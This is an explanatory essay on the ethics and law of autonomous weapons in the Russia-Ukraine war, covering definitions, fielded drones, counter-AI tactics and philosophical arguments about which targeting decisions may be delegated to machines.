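# Setting ethical limits for autonomous weapons that face enemy AI

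## What autonomous weapons are and how they meet enemy AI

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some are decades old. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both armies have filled the front with cheap drones and are putting artificial intelligence (AI) into more and more of them, largely because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides.

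Setting ethical limits for such a weapon means deciding what it may attack on its own and when it must hold fire, hand the decision to a person, or stop. The law of war already applies to these weapons, but states have no agreed standard for applying it. Expert talks in Geneva that might produce one will run to 2028, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The limits are harder to set when the opponent is also a machine, because its software reacts to an attack and engineers keep changing it.

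### A definition by function

The definition above follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs American work on these weapons. (The department took the name Department of War in 2025, and its documents carry either name.) The definition depends on what a weapon does, so a missile, a boat or a drone can meet it, with or without AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) pointed out that Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack enemy radar emitters in the early 1990s, is arguably an autonomous weapon.

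The directive distinguishes between similar kinds of weapon mainly by who selects the target. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack.

| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | The operator's part after launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remotely operated | The operator | Steers the weapon from elsewhere and fires |
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Possibly none: the weapon may track, home in and time its own shot |
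| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watches, and can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | None |

Remote operation describes who steers, so a piloted drone can become semi-autonomous for the last few seconds of its flight. Two terms from the academic debate roughly match the categories in the table. A human *in* the loop starts or approves each attack, which Just Security matches to semi-autonomous weapons. A human *on* the loop watches and can stop an attack, which is closest to operator supervision. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous because it attacks if the supervisor does nothing.

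The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear than it looks in the table. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The operator selected the formation before it broke up, and the directive's wording doesn't settle whether a person or the swarm selected any single tank the drones then attack.

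The same hardware can also belong in different rows of the table, depending on the orders its operators follow. Anduril, an American defence company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. If an army dropped that procedure, the same drone would be an autonomous weapon.

Not everyone accepts this broad definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard" view and note that it includes missile-interception systems and even landmines (which the Pentagon excludes from its directive by a separate clause). A rival "demanding" view adds conditions. In 2017, Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous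 weapons. In 2022, the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard required that a system be able to change its own internal states and perhaps its own rules. Lundgren and Wood object that no army could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so the definition would settle the ethical argument in advance. Their objection is slightly overstated, since almost any computer program changes its internal states as it runs, and Taddeo and Blanchard left rule-changing optional. But the broad definition is more useful for setting limits, because it covers a weapon without anyone first having to agree on how intelligent it is.

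In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still found no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. By November, Lundgren and Wood could quote one from the Geneva experts. It resembles the Pentagon's but adds the condition that the weapon can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this definition is too broad as well, because it may include systems built only to hit equipment. Debris from an intercepted drone, for example, can fall on a town and kill people.

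### Three rules from the law of war

Whoever or whatever selects the target, three rules govern the attack, and later arguments about limits keep coming back to them.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective breaks this rule whatever it hits.

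Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage it anticipates. That balance depends on timing, so a strike on a depot may be lawful at night but unlawful when a school next door lets out.

Precautions are the feasible steps that people planning or carrying out an attack must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and choosing a less harmful weapon. These people must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

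All three depend on someone knowing roughly what is about to happen. But according to Anews, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. This is why the International Committee of the Red Cross worries that the effects of such weapons are hard to predict and limit.

### The weapon and the software above it

Autonomy can be built into a drone or into the software that directs many drones at once. Ukraine's version of that software is Delta. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas, and it now takes in feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, along with reports that civilians send by chatbot. Ukraine flies around 400 types of drone, and Delta tracks where each drone is and whose it is. Russia is building an equivalent named Svod. People still decide on the strikes. By CSIS's count, hitting one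 target with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a commander who makes the decision.

Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to count this layer, the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike, as a weapon. They argue that the Pentagon's own test concerns the human's role in targeting, not what the system is made of. The software will meet that test once it directs drones without an operator in between, which they expect soon. If the definition covers only munitions, the software that makes the decision to kill will not be subject to the testing and accountability that the Pentagon requires for munitions. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether a munition or the program directing it, that can select and attack targets without further human action.

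This follows from the directive's logic and is hard to fault. In their next sentence, however, Bondar and Mande widen the scope to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, and they drop the condition about human intervention. Under that wording, Delta is already a weapon, even though a commander approves every strike, and a program that sorts satellite images might be one too. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, give a reason to treat such programs separately. Software that only advises raises a different worry, chiefly that people defer to its suggestions, and limits on what a machine may attack don't address that. Just Security would tighten the existing definitions rather than rebuild them, though it too expects autonomy to spread into a network of connected platforms. The narrower CSIS definition seems enough. Because even a drone that works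 perfectly will carry out a bad assignment, the limits have to cover any software that can order a strike without human approval.

### What armies have fielded

Most of the systems confirmed in use in Ukraine assist a human pilot. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained how they work in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. A computer on the drone compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at whatever matches. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* recounts one such attack near Borysivka. Russian jamming had already brought down ordinary drones when a pilot named Lipa flew a Bumblebee at a warehouse where scouts had seen signs of a Russian drone crew. His navigator checked the picture against a digital map, Lipa locked the target and flipped a switch, and the Bumblebee flew the last stretch by itself after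 the link was lost. Because a person chose the building, the Bumblebee is a semi-autonomous weapon. According to the manufacturer's documents, Bumblebees had made over 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025.

Ukraine's Hornet may go further. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites analysts who told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them. On this description the Hornet is an autonomous weapon, because a rough area and a general class of targets are not a specific target group. However, the description comes from outside experts and does not rule out an operator confirming the target whenever the link holds. Ukrainians often avoid the word "autonomous". One expert told UNN in September 2026 that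 it was too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, then described an operator guiding a drone to an area where it searches for and identifies the target independently. Whether that drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether the operator had a particular target in mind.

Russia's best-known candidate for an autonomous weapon is the V2U, a loitering munition, or drone that stays in the air until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets with no operator. CSIS's paper is inconsistent about how far Russia has got. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest. Later, urging the United States to hurry, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems"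 and learning from every engagement. The two statements can be reconciled, because by end-to-end autonomy they mean a drone that takes a goal and works out its own route, navigation, target and method of attack, whereas the Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets on its own. But Bondar and Mande don't draw that distinction, and their case for urgency relies heavily on the second statement.

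Wreckage can provide some evidence of whether AI chose a target. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that Ukrainian investigators had examined this wreck and others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. They found an Nvidia computer module and unencrypted object-recognition software, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Those parts show that the drone could recognise objects, but a drone that only homes in on a target its pilot has locked needs much the same parts. To prove that AI chose the target, the investigators would also have to rule out that a pilot did.

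Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, warned in spring 2025 that Russia was deploying drones that identify and strike targets without operator input, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025). But in June 2026, speaking mainly of Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, he said that AI that picks its own target was in the early stages of combat testing on both sides, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*. Russia has probably used some self-targeting drones in combat, in unknown numbers, but the evidence seems to come almost entirely from Ukraine, a party to the war. Such doubts can last for years. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunting retreating fighters in Libya without a data link. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous,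 which the manufacturer still disputes.

Drones now also attack other drones. Russia has fitted Shaheds with rear cameras to detect and evade interceptors, tportal reports. According to CSIS, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 missiles. The cameras are good evidence that interceptors and Shaheds meet in combat, but they don't show whether the interceptors select their own targets or home in on ones that a pilot has chosen.

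Armed uncrewed aircraft are further behind. In February 2026, Wood and colleagues listed Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma as under development. The general aim is to build "wingmen" that a human pilot directs. The German firm Helsing had already let its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter, with a human on board to supervise, in an air combat trial against a piloted Gripen.

Just Security knew of no report that the United States was running an offensive weapon fully autonomously, and of no direct Pentagon statement ruling this out. A Pentagon official came close to ruling it out in June 2026, telling Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which reported that statement, also described a targeting doctrine, approved that April without publicity,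 in which AI would start actions while humans monitor them. This would move humans from being in the loop, the present practice, to being on the loop. The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### How one side's AI meets the other's

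In the simplest case, the enemy's AI is a target. An interceptor attacks a Shahed as a materiel target, meaning a piece of equipment rather than a person. Nobody is aboard, so the rules that protect civilians apply mostly to where the wreckage lands. An attack can also leave the airframe untouched. Jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) disrupt a machine's ability to communicate or navigate, often across a whole area, and Lundgren and Wood doubt that this counts as a strike on a physical object. Any step that makes an enemy's AI misperceive, misclassify or fail is an *anti-AI countermeasure*, including the use of decoys and altered markings. An attack on the directing software would have wider effects. Delta, for instance, handles friend-or-foe identification, so an enemy who corrupted it without shutting it down might send Ukrainian drones at Ukrainian soldiers.

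Enemies also use AI to attack, which leaves defenders little time to respond. Russia launches Shaheds in waves of several hundred, and Ukraine claims that its Avengers software identifies a target in 2.2 seconds. A person who must approve every shot soon becomes the slowest part of the defence. Wood and colleagues expect commanders to start treating the human as a bottleneck, which would push operators from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and perhaps out of it. An enemy can also interfere with a weapon's perception as well as damage it physically. The Pentagon's directive defines weapon failure to include the effects of decoys, spoofing and jamming along with ordinary malfunction, so an army that follows it can't dismiss the deception of a weapon as bad luck. If the weapon then damages people or objects that its operators never meant to target, the result is an *unintended engagement*, and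 the directive requires designers to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

An enemy AI that makes its own decisions is harder to plan for, because planners have to predict its reactions. A Shahed drone with a rear camera, for example, may turn when an interceptor closes in and come down somewhere neither side chose. The German armed forces have backed a simulation project, GhostPlay, in which one AI runs an attacking drone swarm while another tries to improve the air defence in real time. Such programs learn by playing millions of simulated games, and they find moves that a human would never consider. Wood and colleagues see this as both the attraction and the danger, because people may be unable to explain or foresee those moves. Simulations are also limited because their builders have to guess how the opponent will behave. The real enemy's software is secret, so no army can test its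 weapon against the current version before the two meet in the air. Two such systems reacting to each other could also cause *escalation*, a rise in the intensity, area or kind of force, before any commander notices.

### What a range of acceptable behaviour has to specify

A *range of acceptable behaviour* is the set of actions that a weapon may take on its own, together with the conditions under which it must hold fire, ask a person or stop. It must specify an area, a length of time and the targets, which need a narrower description than "any armoured vehicle". It must also cover difficult cases, such as when a tank formation has scattered, a possible target poorly matches the stored examples, or a Shahed drone has turned back over a city with an interceptor behind it. Someone must have the authority to change any part of the range once the weapon is in service.

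The Pentagon's directive begins to define such a range. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that fit its commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Jamming cuts off contact with the operator, so the army has to decide beforehand what the weapon does when that happens. Ukraine has chosen to have the weapon continue its attack if it has already locked onto a target.

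An enemy who adapts makes all of this hard to fix in advance. The directive requires that weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but the countermeasures that are realistic during testing may differ from those a weapon meets a year later. AI Frontiers' reporter, who spent time with Ukrainian drone units, met a pilot in 2023 who predicted that Russian soldiers would start using civilian vehicles to escape the drones. By May 2025, according to the reporter, Russian troops were using both civilian vehicles and civilian clothes in their operations. Ukraine then changed its drone training so that crews treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats, and one soldier had seen AI guidance lock onto a vehicle whether it was civilian or not. This is one reporter's account, from one side of one war, but it shows a limit failing in a way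 that no laboratory test would reveal. Sparing civilian cars gave Russian troops a reason to drive them, which in turn gave Ukrainian crews a reason to stop sparing them.

Both armies also take each other's weapons apart. VTC News reports that Russian specialists wrote two technical reports on a damaged Bumblebee from the front line. The Ukrainians could read the recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia wreck. An army that writes its limits into a weapon should expect the enemy to read them and change how it paints, parks and flies its equipment in response. Encryption would slow this down, but an opponent could still work out the limits by watching what the weapon does not attack.

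## Which decisions may be handed to a machine

Before an army can define a range of acceptable behaviour for a weapon, it has to settle which decisions a machine may make. Philosophers have debated this for about twenty years, mostly about the decision to kill a person. Some of their arguments apply better than others to a weapon that targets another machine, and some have little bearing on decisions that could widen a war.

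### Who answers for the deaths

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly stand trial for the machine's act:

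1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because a machine that learns from experience makes choices they neither control nor predict.
3. The commander cannot, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. Therefore an army may not use such a weapon.

The opening premise rests on a view of what soldiers owe each other. Sparrow writes that to kill an enemy when nobody will answer for his death is to treat him "like vermin". He also considers a future machine that could suffer and so be punished. He thinks sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

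The premise about the commander is the easiest to attack. Sparrow accepts that an officer is responsible for artillery shells that miss their targets. He compares a machine that picks its own targets to a child soldier, who acts too independently for his commander to control him but doesn't understand enough to be blamed. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from child soldiers. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, is responsible for the people those children killed, because he gave weapons to people who weren't competent to use them. MacIntosh (2017) thinks the problem is hardly new. An army that deploys a robot deputises an agent it doesn't directly control, as it does with every soldier, and law and morality have long regulated that relationship.

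These replies cover commanders who could have foreseen the danger, but not a well-tested weapon that fails once in a way nobody foresaw. War already involves deaths like that. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, the victims were girls cutting grass with sickles who were mistaken for armed men. An honest and reasonable mistake of this kind is not a war crime. Sparrow answers that accidents happen with any weapon, and that he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to blame. That seems right, but it narrows his conclusion considerably. He puts the autonomous weapons of his own day in the same class as other long-range weapons that can go wrong, and nothing suggests that the drones now flying in Ukraine revise their own goals, as the machine in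 his example does.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's machine is incoherent even as a thought experiment. Either the machine makes genuine decisions and is responsible for them, or it doesn't, and responsibility falls on the people who designed and deployed it. The philosopher Kevin Schieman takes a middle position, granting that people will obviously bear some responsibility for what lethal robots do, but looking for the gap in the share that a soldier would otherwise have carried.

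Criminal law is harder to apply. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, notes the argument that a machine has no guilty mind, so the threat of prosecution cannot encourage responsible use. It makes more sense to try the person who switched the weapon on, but a court might find it unfair to convict her for something she couldn't predict. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups listed the erosion of accountability among the dangers when they called for treaty negotiations in November.

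An army can meet most of this objection by requiring a named officer to accept responsibility, before launch, for the area, the time and the class of target. If the weapon's behaviour is too unpredictable for anyone to accept that responsibility honestly, the army doesn't launch it. Requiring a person to approve each shot wouldn't necessarily be better. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an icon because AI has labelled it hostile. The pilot makes the final decision, but relies on the AI for everything that matters in it.

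### Dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and Christof Heyns, formerly the United Nations' expert on extrajudicial executions, would object to letting a machine decide to kill even if somebody accepted responsibility. In their view, a killing respects the victim's dignity only if someone who understands the value of a human life has considered whether to take it. A machine lacks that understanding, so when it decides to kill, it treats the victim as an object, even if he is a lawful target whom a soldier would also have shot.

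The objection to letting machines decide to kill draws much of its public force from revulsion. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, by ICRAC, a group of scholars who campaign for limits on military robots, says that almost everyone who considered the idea found it abhorrent. The article proposes a "Principle of Human Control" on that basis, but acknowledges that it may be impossible to derive the principle from existing law or philosophy.

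Simpson and Müller reply that the revulsion will probably fade, as shoppers' dislike of self-checkout tills did, and that hardly anyone now thinks artillery more disrespectful than a sword. They add that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect. The point about familiarity is weak, since people can get used to things that wrong them. The comparison with artillery is much stronger. A shell understands nothing, and the gunners may never see whom it hits. If artillery is acceptable, the objection can't be that the weapon lacks understanding, and the difference has to be in the human decision behind it. A battery commander has decided to fire on a particular trench, whereas someone who releases an autonomous weapon may have decided only on a type of target somewhere in an area.

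On this reading, the dignity objection gets stronger as the area grows and the description of the target gets vaguer. It gives an army a reason to set narrow limits even where wide ones would lead to no more civilian deaths. Defenders of autonomous weapons also complain that the objection romanticises soldiers, who rarely reflect on anybody's worth in battle. They have a point, although soldiers can at least hesitate.

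In a later paper, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow finds the case that these weapons are evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a ban. Before taking up that case, he provisionally concludes that the other criticisms don't rule out constrained use against particular kinds of target, though he is much less hopeful about using the weapons against infantry in cities.

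### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser complained in 2015 that most objections to autonomous weapons concern faults that engineers might fix, or count equally against driverless cars. They wanted an objection that would hold against a machine with no faults. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), by John Danaher, sets out the first part of their case:

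1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if programmers can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules.
2. They cannot, because any list of rules will meet cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second part adds just war theory's requirement that people who kill in war do so for the right reasons. A machine without moral judgement has no such reasons, even when it hits exactly the people it should.

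Danaher doubted the premise about rules because machine learning lets a program infer its own principles from examples. His reply looks stronger now that developers routinely train target-recognition software on examples. But a program can learn to tell tanks from tractors without having any reason to attack tanks, so the point about reasons still holds.

To support their objection to autonomous weapons, Purves and his colleagues imagine a soldier who enlists because he hates the enemy's race but kills only lawful targets. Sending him seems wrong, even though nobody could fault his conduct. The comparison is flawed because the soldier has a bad reason for killing, while the machine has none. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) says that such machines inherit their goals from people. If so, the reasons to examine are those of the people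 who set the goals.

The objection is harder to defend when the machine makes fewer mistakes. Danaher asks readers to compare a soldier with sound moral judgement, who selects the wrong target 20 percent of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgement and does so 5 percent of the time. Preferring the soldier means accepting three more wrong targets in every twenty choices for the sake of better motives. Purves and his colleagues claim only that there is always a reason against delegation, which much better performance could outweigh. Their argument therefore raises the standard a machine has to meet, because the soldier should do the job if both make as many mistakes.

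### Obeying the law better than soldiers do

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has designed software to block unlawful shots, thinks machines can beat that standard. He argues that soldiers break the law of war when they are frightened, exhausted or angry, which machines never are. A machine also has no life to protect, so it can wait until it is sure of a target where a soldier might shoot first. If it would therefore break the law less often than the soldier it replaces, using it would save innocent people. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* stresses that the machine only has to outperform the average soldier and needn't be morally perfect.

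Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a survey the US Army's Surgeon General conducted in 2006, during the Iraq war. Troops admitted to abuses, and many didn't know what counted as a war crime. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

That is good evidence that people fall short, but it doesn't show that machines would do better. CNA's figure from Afghanistan suggests why that is harder to show. Much of the problem was perception, and software that reads a camera image could also mistake a sickle for a rifle. Schieman (2022) argues that following rules is harder for a machine than it appears, because people are least aware of the things their minds do best. When someone surrenders, for example, a soldier sees at once what a raised hand means, or at least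 that it might mean something.

The advantage of patience also depends on what the army wants. Commanders who face fast enemy machines may set their own weapons to fire on less evidence, and one software update can lower the threshold for every weapon in the fleet. Arkin's argument is sound if its condition holds, which has to be judged for each weapon, target and place. The condition is far more likely to hold when the targets are warships at sea than when they are people in a town.

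### Moving risk away from soldiers

Strawser, who co-wrote the right-reasons objection, had earlier given the standard argument for keeping soldiers out of danger. His Principle of Unnecessary Risk (2010) holds that a commander who orders someone to pursue a good goal should not expose that person to lethal danger unless the danger helps achieve it. Because drones keep their pilots out of danger, he concludes that an army fighting a just war ought to use them unless doing so violates another demand of justice. On this view, according to the Blog of the APA, drones are the latest in a line of weapons that runs from the spear to the tank.

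Strawser was writing about remotely piloted aircraft. Extending the principle to autonomous weapons requires showing that autonomy protects soldiers whom remote control would leave exposed. Autonomy adds almost no protection for a pilot on another continent. It may add much more in Ukraine, where drone crews work near the front and the enemy hunts them, as the Bumblebee attack near Borysivka showed. The principle does not set a limit on how much danger an army may shift to civilians in exchange.

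Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability that morality or law requires given the expense of building it and the consequences of failure. If a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys a bridge built to that level, people may die without anyone being to blame. They think the same can be true of a weapon. They imagine one that attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and argue that its use could be permissible if the risk it imposes is fair.

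Let *r1* be the risk of unjust death that enemy civilians face from an all-human force, and *r2* the risk they face from a force that includes autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller set two conditions:

- *r2* must be lower than *r1*.
- *r2* must be as low as technology allows.

Autonomous weapons may seem unfair because they remove the danger to the attacker's soldiers but not to the enemy's civilians. To test this objection, Simpson and Müller imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 will probably die. One policy would cut the deaths to 11 but unfairly raise the risk to a million of those people fivefold, to 1 in 100,000. A second policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, leaving 10 deaths. Everyone gains from the second policy, though unequally, and Simpson and Müller think those who gain less could not reasonably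 reject it. An autonomous weapon that meets both conditions distributes risk as the second policy does.

The reasoning is persuasive, but its conclusion depends on whether an army counts the risk per attack or the total risk from all attacks, and the total is what matters to civilians. Danaher's machine errs a quarter as often as his soldier, so an army that used it to make five times as many attacks would hit more wrong targets than before. Cheap drones make such an increase realistic. The choice of baseline also matters, because the practical alternative to an autonomous drone is now often a piloted one. If a person's approval would lower the risk and the communications link allows it, the second condition seems to require keeping that person in the decision.

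Someone must also decide how much risk is tolerable. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose setting thresholds by combining the size of the risk with how much risk a community is willing to accept, but they admit it is hard to say which community that should be. The enemy's civilians are the most exposed, and no defence ministry consults them.

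Simpson and Müller leave open whether *r2* will be lower. They expect their conditions to be easiest to meet in the air, under water, in space and on nearly uninhabited land. In 2015 they also suggested that robots might safely hunt pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns in parts of Syria. That looks less safe given AI Frontiers' account of Russian troops switching to civilian vehicles.

### If the enemy removes its humans

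Sparrow predicted in 2007 that once one nation could field weapons that work without human oversight, every other nation would have a powerful incentive to follow. Such weapons react faster, and nobody can disable them by jamming a radio link. Heller (2023) describes an "increasingly frantic race" for the precision, speed and protection of troops that they might offer. An incentive isn't a permission, though. To justify following the enemy, the argument needs more steps:

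1. The enemy's weapons no longer wait for human approval.
2. A force that still waits for approval will lose to them.
3. A state may do what it must to avoid losing.
4. Therefore the state may stop requiring approval too.

The claim that the slower force will lose holds only in some fights. *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides by John Canning of a US Navy weapons laboratory, gives the example of a Patriot air-defence battery. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers about a mile a second, so a battery that detects it 50 miles away has less than a minute to respond. A person could not approve every shot against a large salvo. An attack on a bridge or a parked column can usually wait for a person's approval, however fast the enemy's software is.

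Even where speed decides the fight, the permission to hand decisions to a machine to avoid losing could rest on military necessity, reciprocity or fairness to one's own soldiers, and each of these justifies different things.

Military necessity allows a force to take the measures it needs to defeat the enemy, so long as the law of war doesn't forbid them. It can justify removing human approval from a defensive system when approval would make the defence fail and the system can still tell military targets from civilian ones. It cannot excuse a weapon that fails to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because the ban on such weapons already takes necessity into account. An army that claims necessity should also have to show that waiting for approval would weaken its defence, and that more operators or better shelters wouldn't solve the problem.

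Reciprocity justifies less than people tend to assume. If two states have promised each other to keep humans in the loop and one breaks the promise, the other may have grounds to stop keeping it. But the enemy's civilians made no such promise, and the law protects them whatever their army does. If the dignity objection is sound, it also protects each enemy soldier as an individual, including conscripts, who don't choose their army's targeting software.

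Fairness to soldiers is the most sympathetic of the three. A state that deliberately slows down its weapons and sends soldiers to face faster machines owes those soldiers an explanation. Strawser's principle supports giving them autonomous protection, above all against incoming drones and missiles. There is a long-running dispute over whether it also supports moving danger from soldiers to enemy civilians. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, writing about Israel's fight against terrorism, proposed that a state give its own soldiers priority in some circumstances. Simpson and Müller reject that view, so they insist that civilians end up safer than before.

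An enemy's choice to use AI can justify faster defence against its machines, but it gives no reason to let a weapon search a wider area for people to kill.

Simpson and Müller add that states don't always follow each other. Most countries gave up anti-personnel landmines under the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, although the mines were useful and some rivals kept them. That precedent weakened in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined.

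### When the target is a machine

Canning proposed drawing the line by target. "Let the machines target other machines," he advised in his slides, and let people target people. A weapon would attack enemy weapons on its own, and an operator would take over whenever the target was human, using a dial to switch modes. The Register reported the idea in April 2007 in *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots*. Canning's motive was partly practical. He complained that the Navy was effectively assigning an operator to every armed uncrewed system, which made large numbers of them slow and expensive.

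Limiting machines to targeting weapons, rather than the people using them, is a policy that the law doesn't require. Canning quotes a military lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who explained that a force may lawfully target a gunman, his gun or both. Canning still wanted to restrict machines to the gun, for political as well as legal reasons. He noted that anti-tank mines had caused much less international dispute than anti-personnel mines.

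Canning's examples show that "machine" needs a stricter definition than he gave it. The Phalanx gun and the Patriot shoot at incoming missiles, but he also cites the Tomahawk anti-ship missile and the CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo at passing submarines. Both of these target vessels with crews aboard. Canning concedes that people may die as a "secondary consequence", but that distinction matters very little to a submarine crew. He would also have his machines destroy the source of any fire they came under, arguing that hostile intent was already clear, but that source is often a person. For rifles, he suggests first using non-lethal devices to drive soldiers away from their weapons, which at least gives them a chance to live.

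The proposal works best when the target is equipment with nobody aboard, such as an attack drone. The three objections to delegated killing mostly don't apply in this case. No one has to answer for a drone's destruction as they would for a person's death, a drone has no dignity to violate, and destroying equipment doesn't require good motives. The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people but only restrict those aimed at objects.

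The remaining risk is that the weapon misidentifies its target. A weapon permitted to attack only uncrewed aircraft still has to recognise them, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft by mistake. Shape is an unreliable guide, since Ukraine has converted A-22 light aircraft, which private pilots also fly, into long-range attack drones. On the ground, Ukrainian units use robots to evacuate wounded soldiers, so a vehicle with no driver may still have a person on it. If the weapon kills that person, every objection to letting machines kill people applies again, and the army will have to show that its method of checking for people was good enough.

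People near the target are also at risk. An interceptor that hits a Shahed over a city drops debris on the city, but waiting may either bring the drone over open fields or let it reach a block of flats. Deciding when to fire still requires a judgement about proportionality, but the fairness argument is easier to make here than for any other autonomous weapon, because the people under the debris are usually the ones the interceptor is protecting. Simpson and Müller compare their case to a dam that might burst but makes the villagers below safer than they were when the river flooded. That comparison fits city air defence better than it fits an attack on someone else's territory.

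An enemy can exploit these risks. Canning worried that an opponent might trick an uncrewed weapon into killing the wrong people, and wanted every machine to record its sensor data as evidence of the enemy's guilt. A recording may settle who was to blame, but it won't stop the attack, and the war may have changed by the time anyone reviews it.

### Decisions that widen a war

Letting a machine decide to destroy an uncrewed aircraft can raise different objections from letting it decide to kill a soldier. If a weapon destroys a surveillance drone over a neutral country's waters, nobody dies, but the drone's owner may retaliate and the neutral state may become involved. If a weapon kills a soldier in a battle already under way, it takes a life but doesn't widen the conflict.

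Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, observes that writers on autonomous weapons have paid less attention to how wars begin than to how armies fight them. Just war theory sets separate conditions for starting a war, including a just cause, last resort and legitimate authority. Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, takes a similar list from the Pentagon's law of war manual. The first condition on that list is that a competent authority wages the war for a public purpose. Under these conditions, only people who hold the relevant political office may commit a state to a new or wider war, so a machine, which holds no office, may not.

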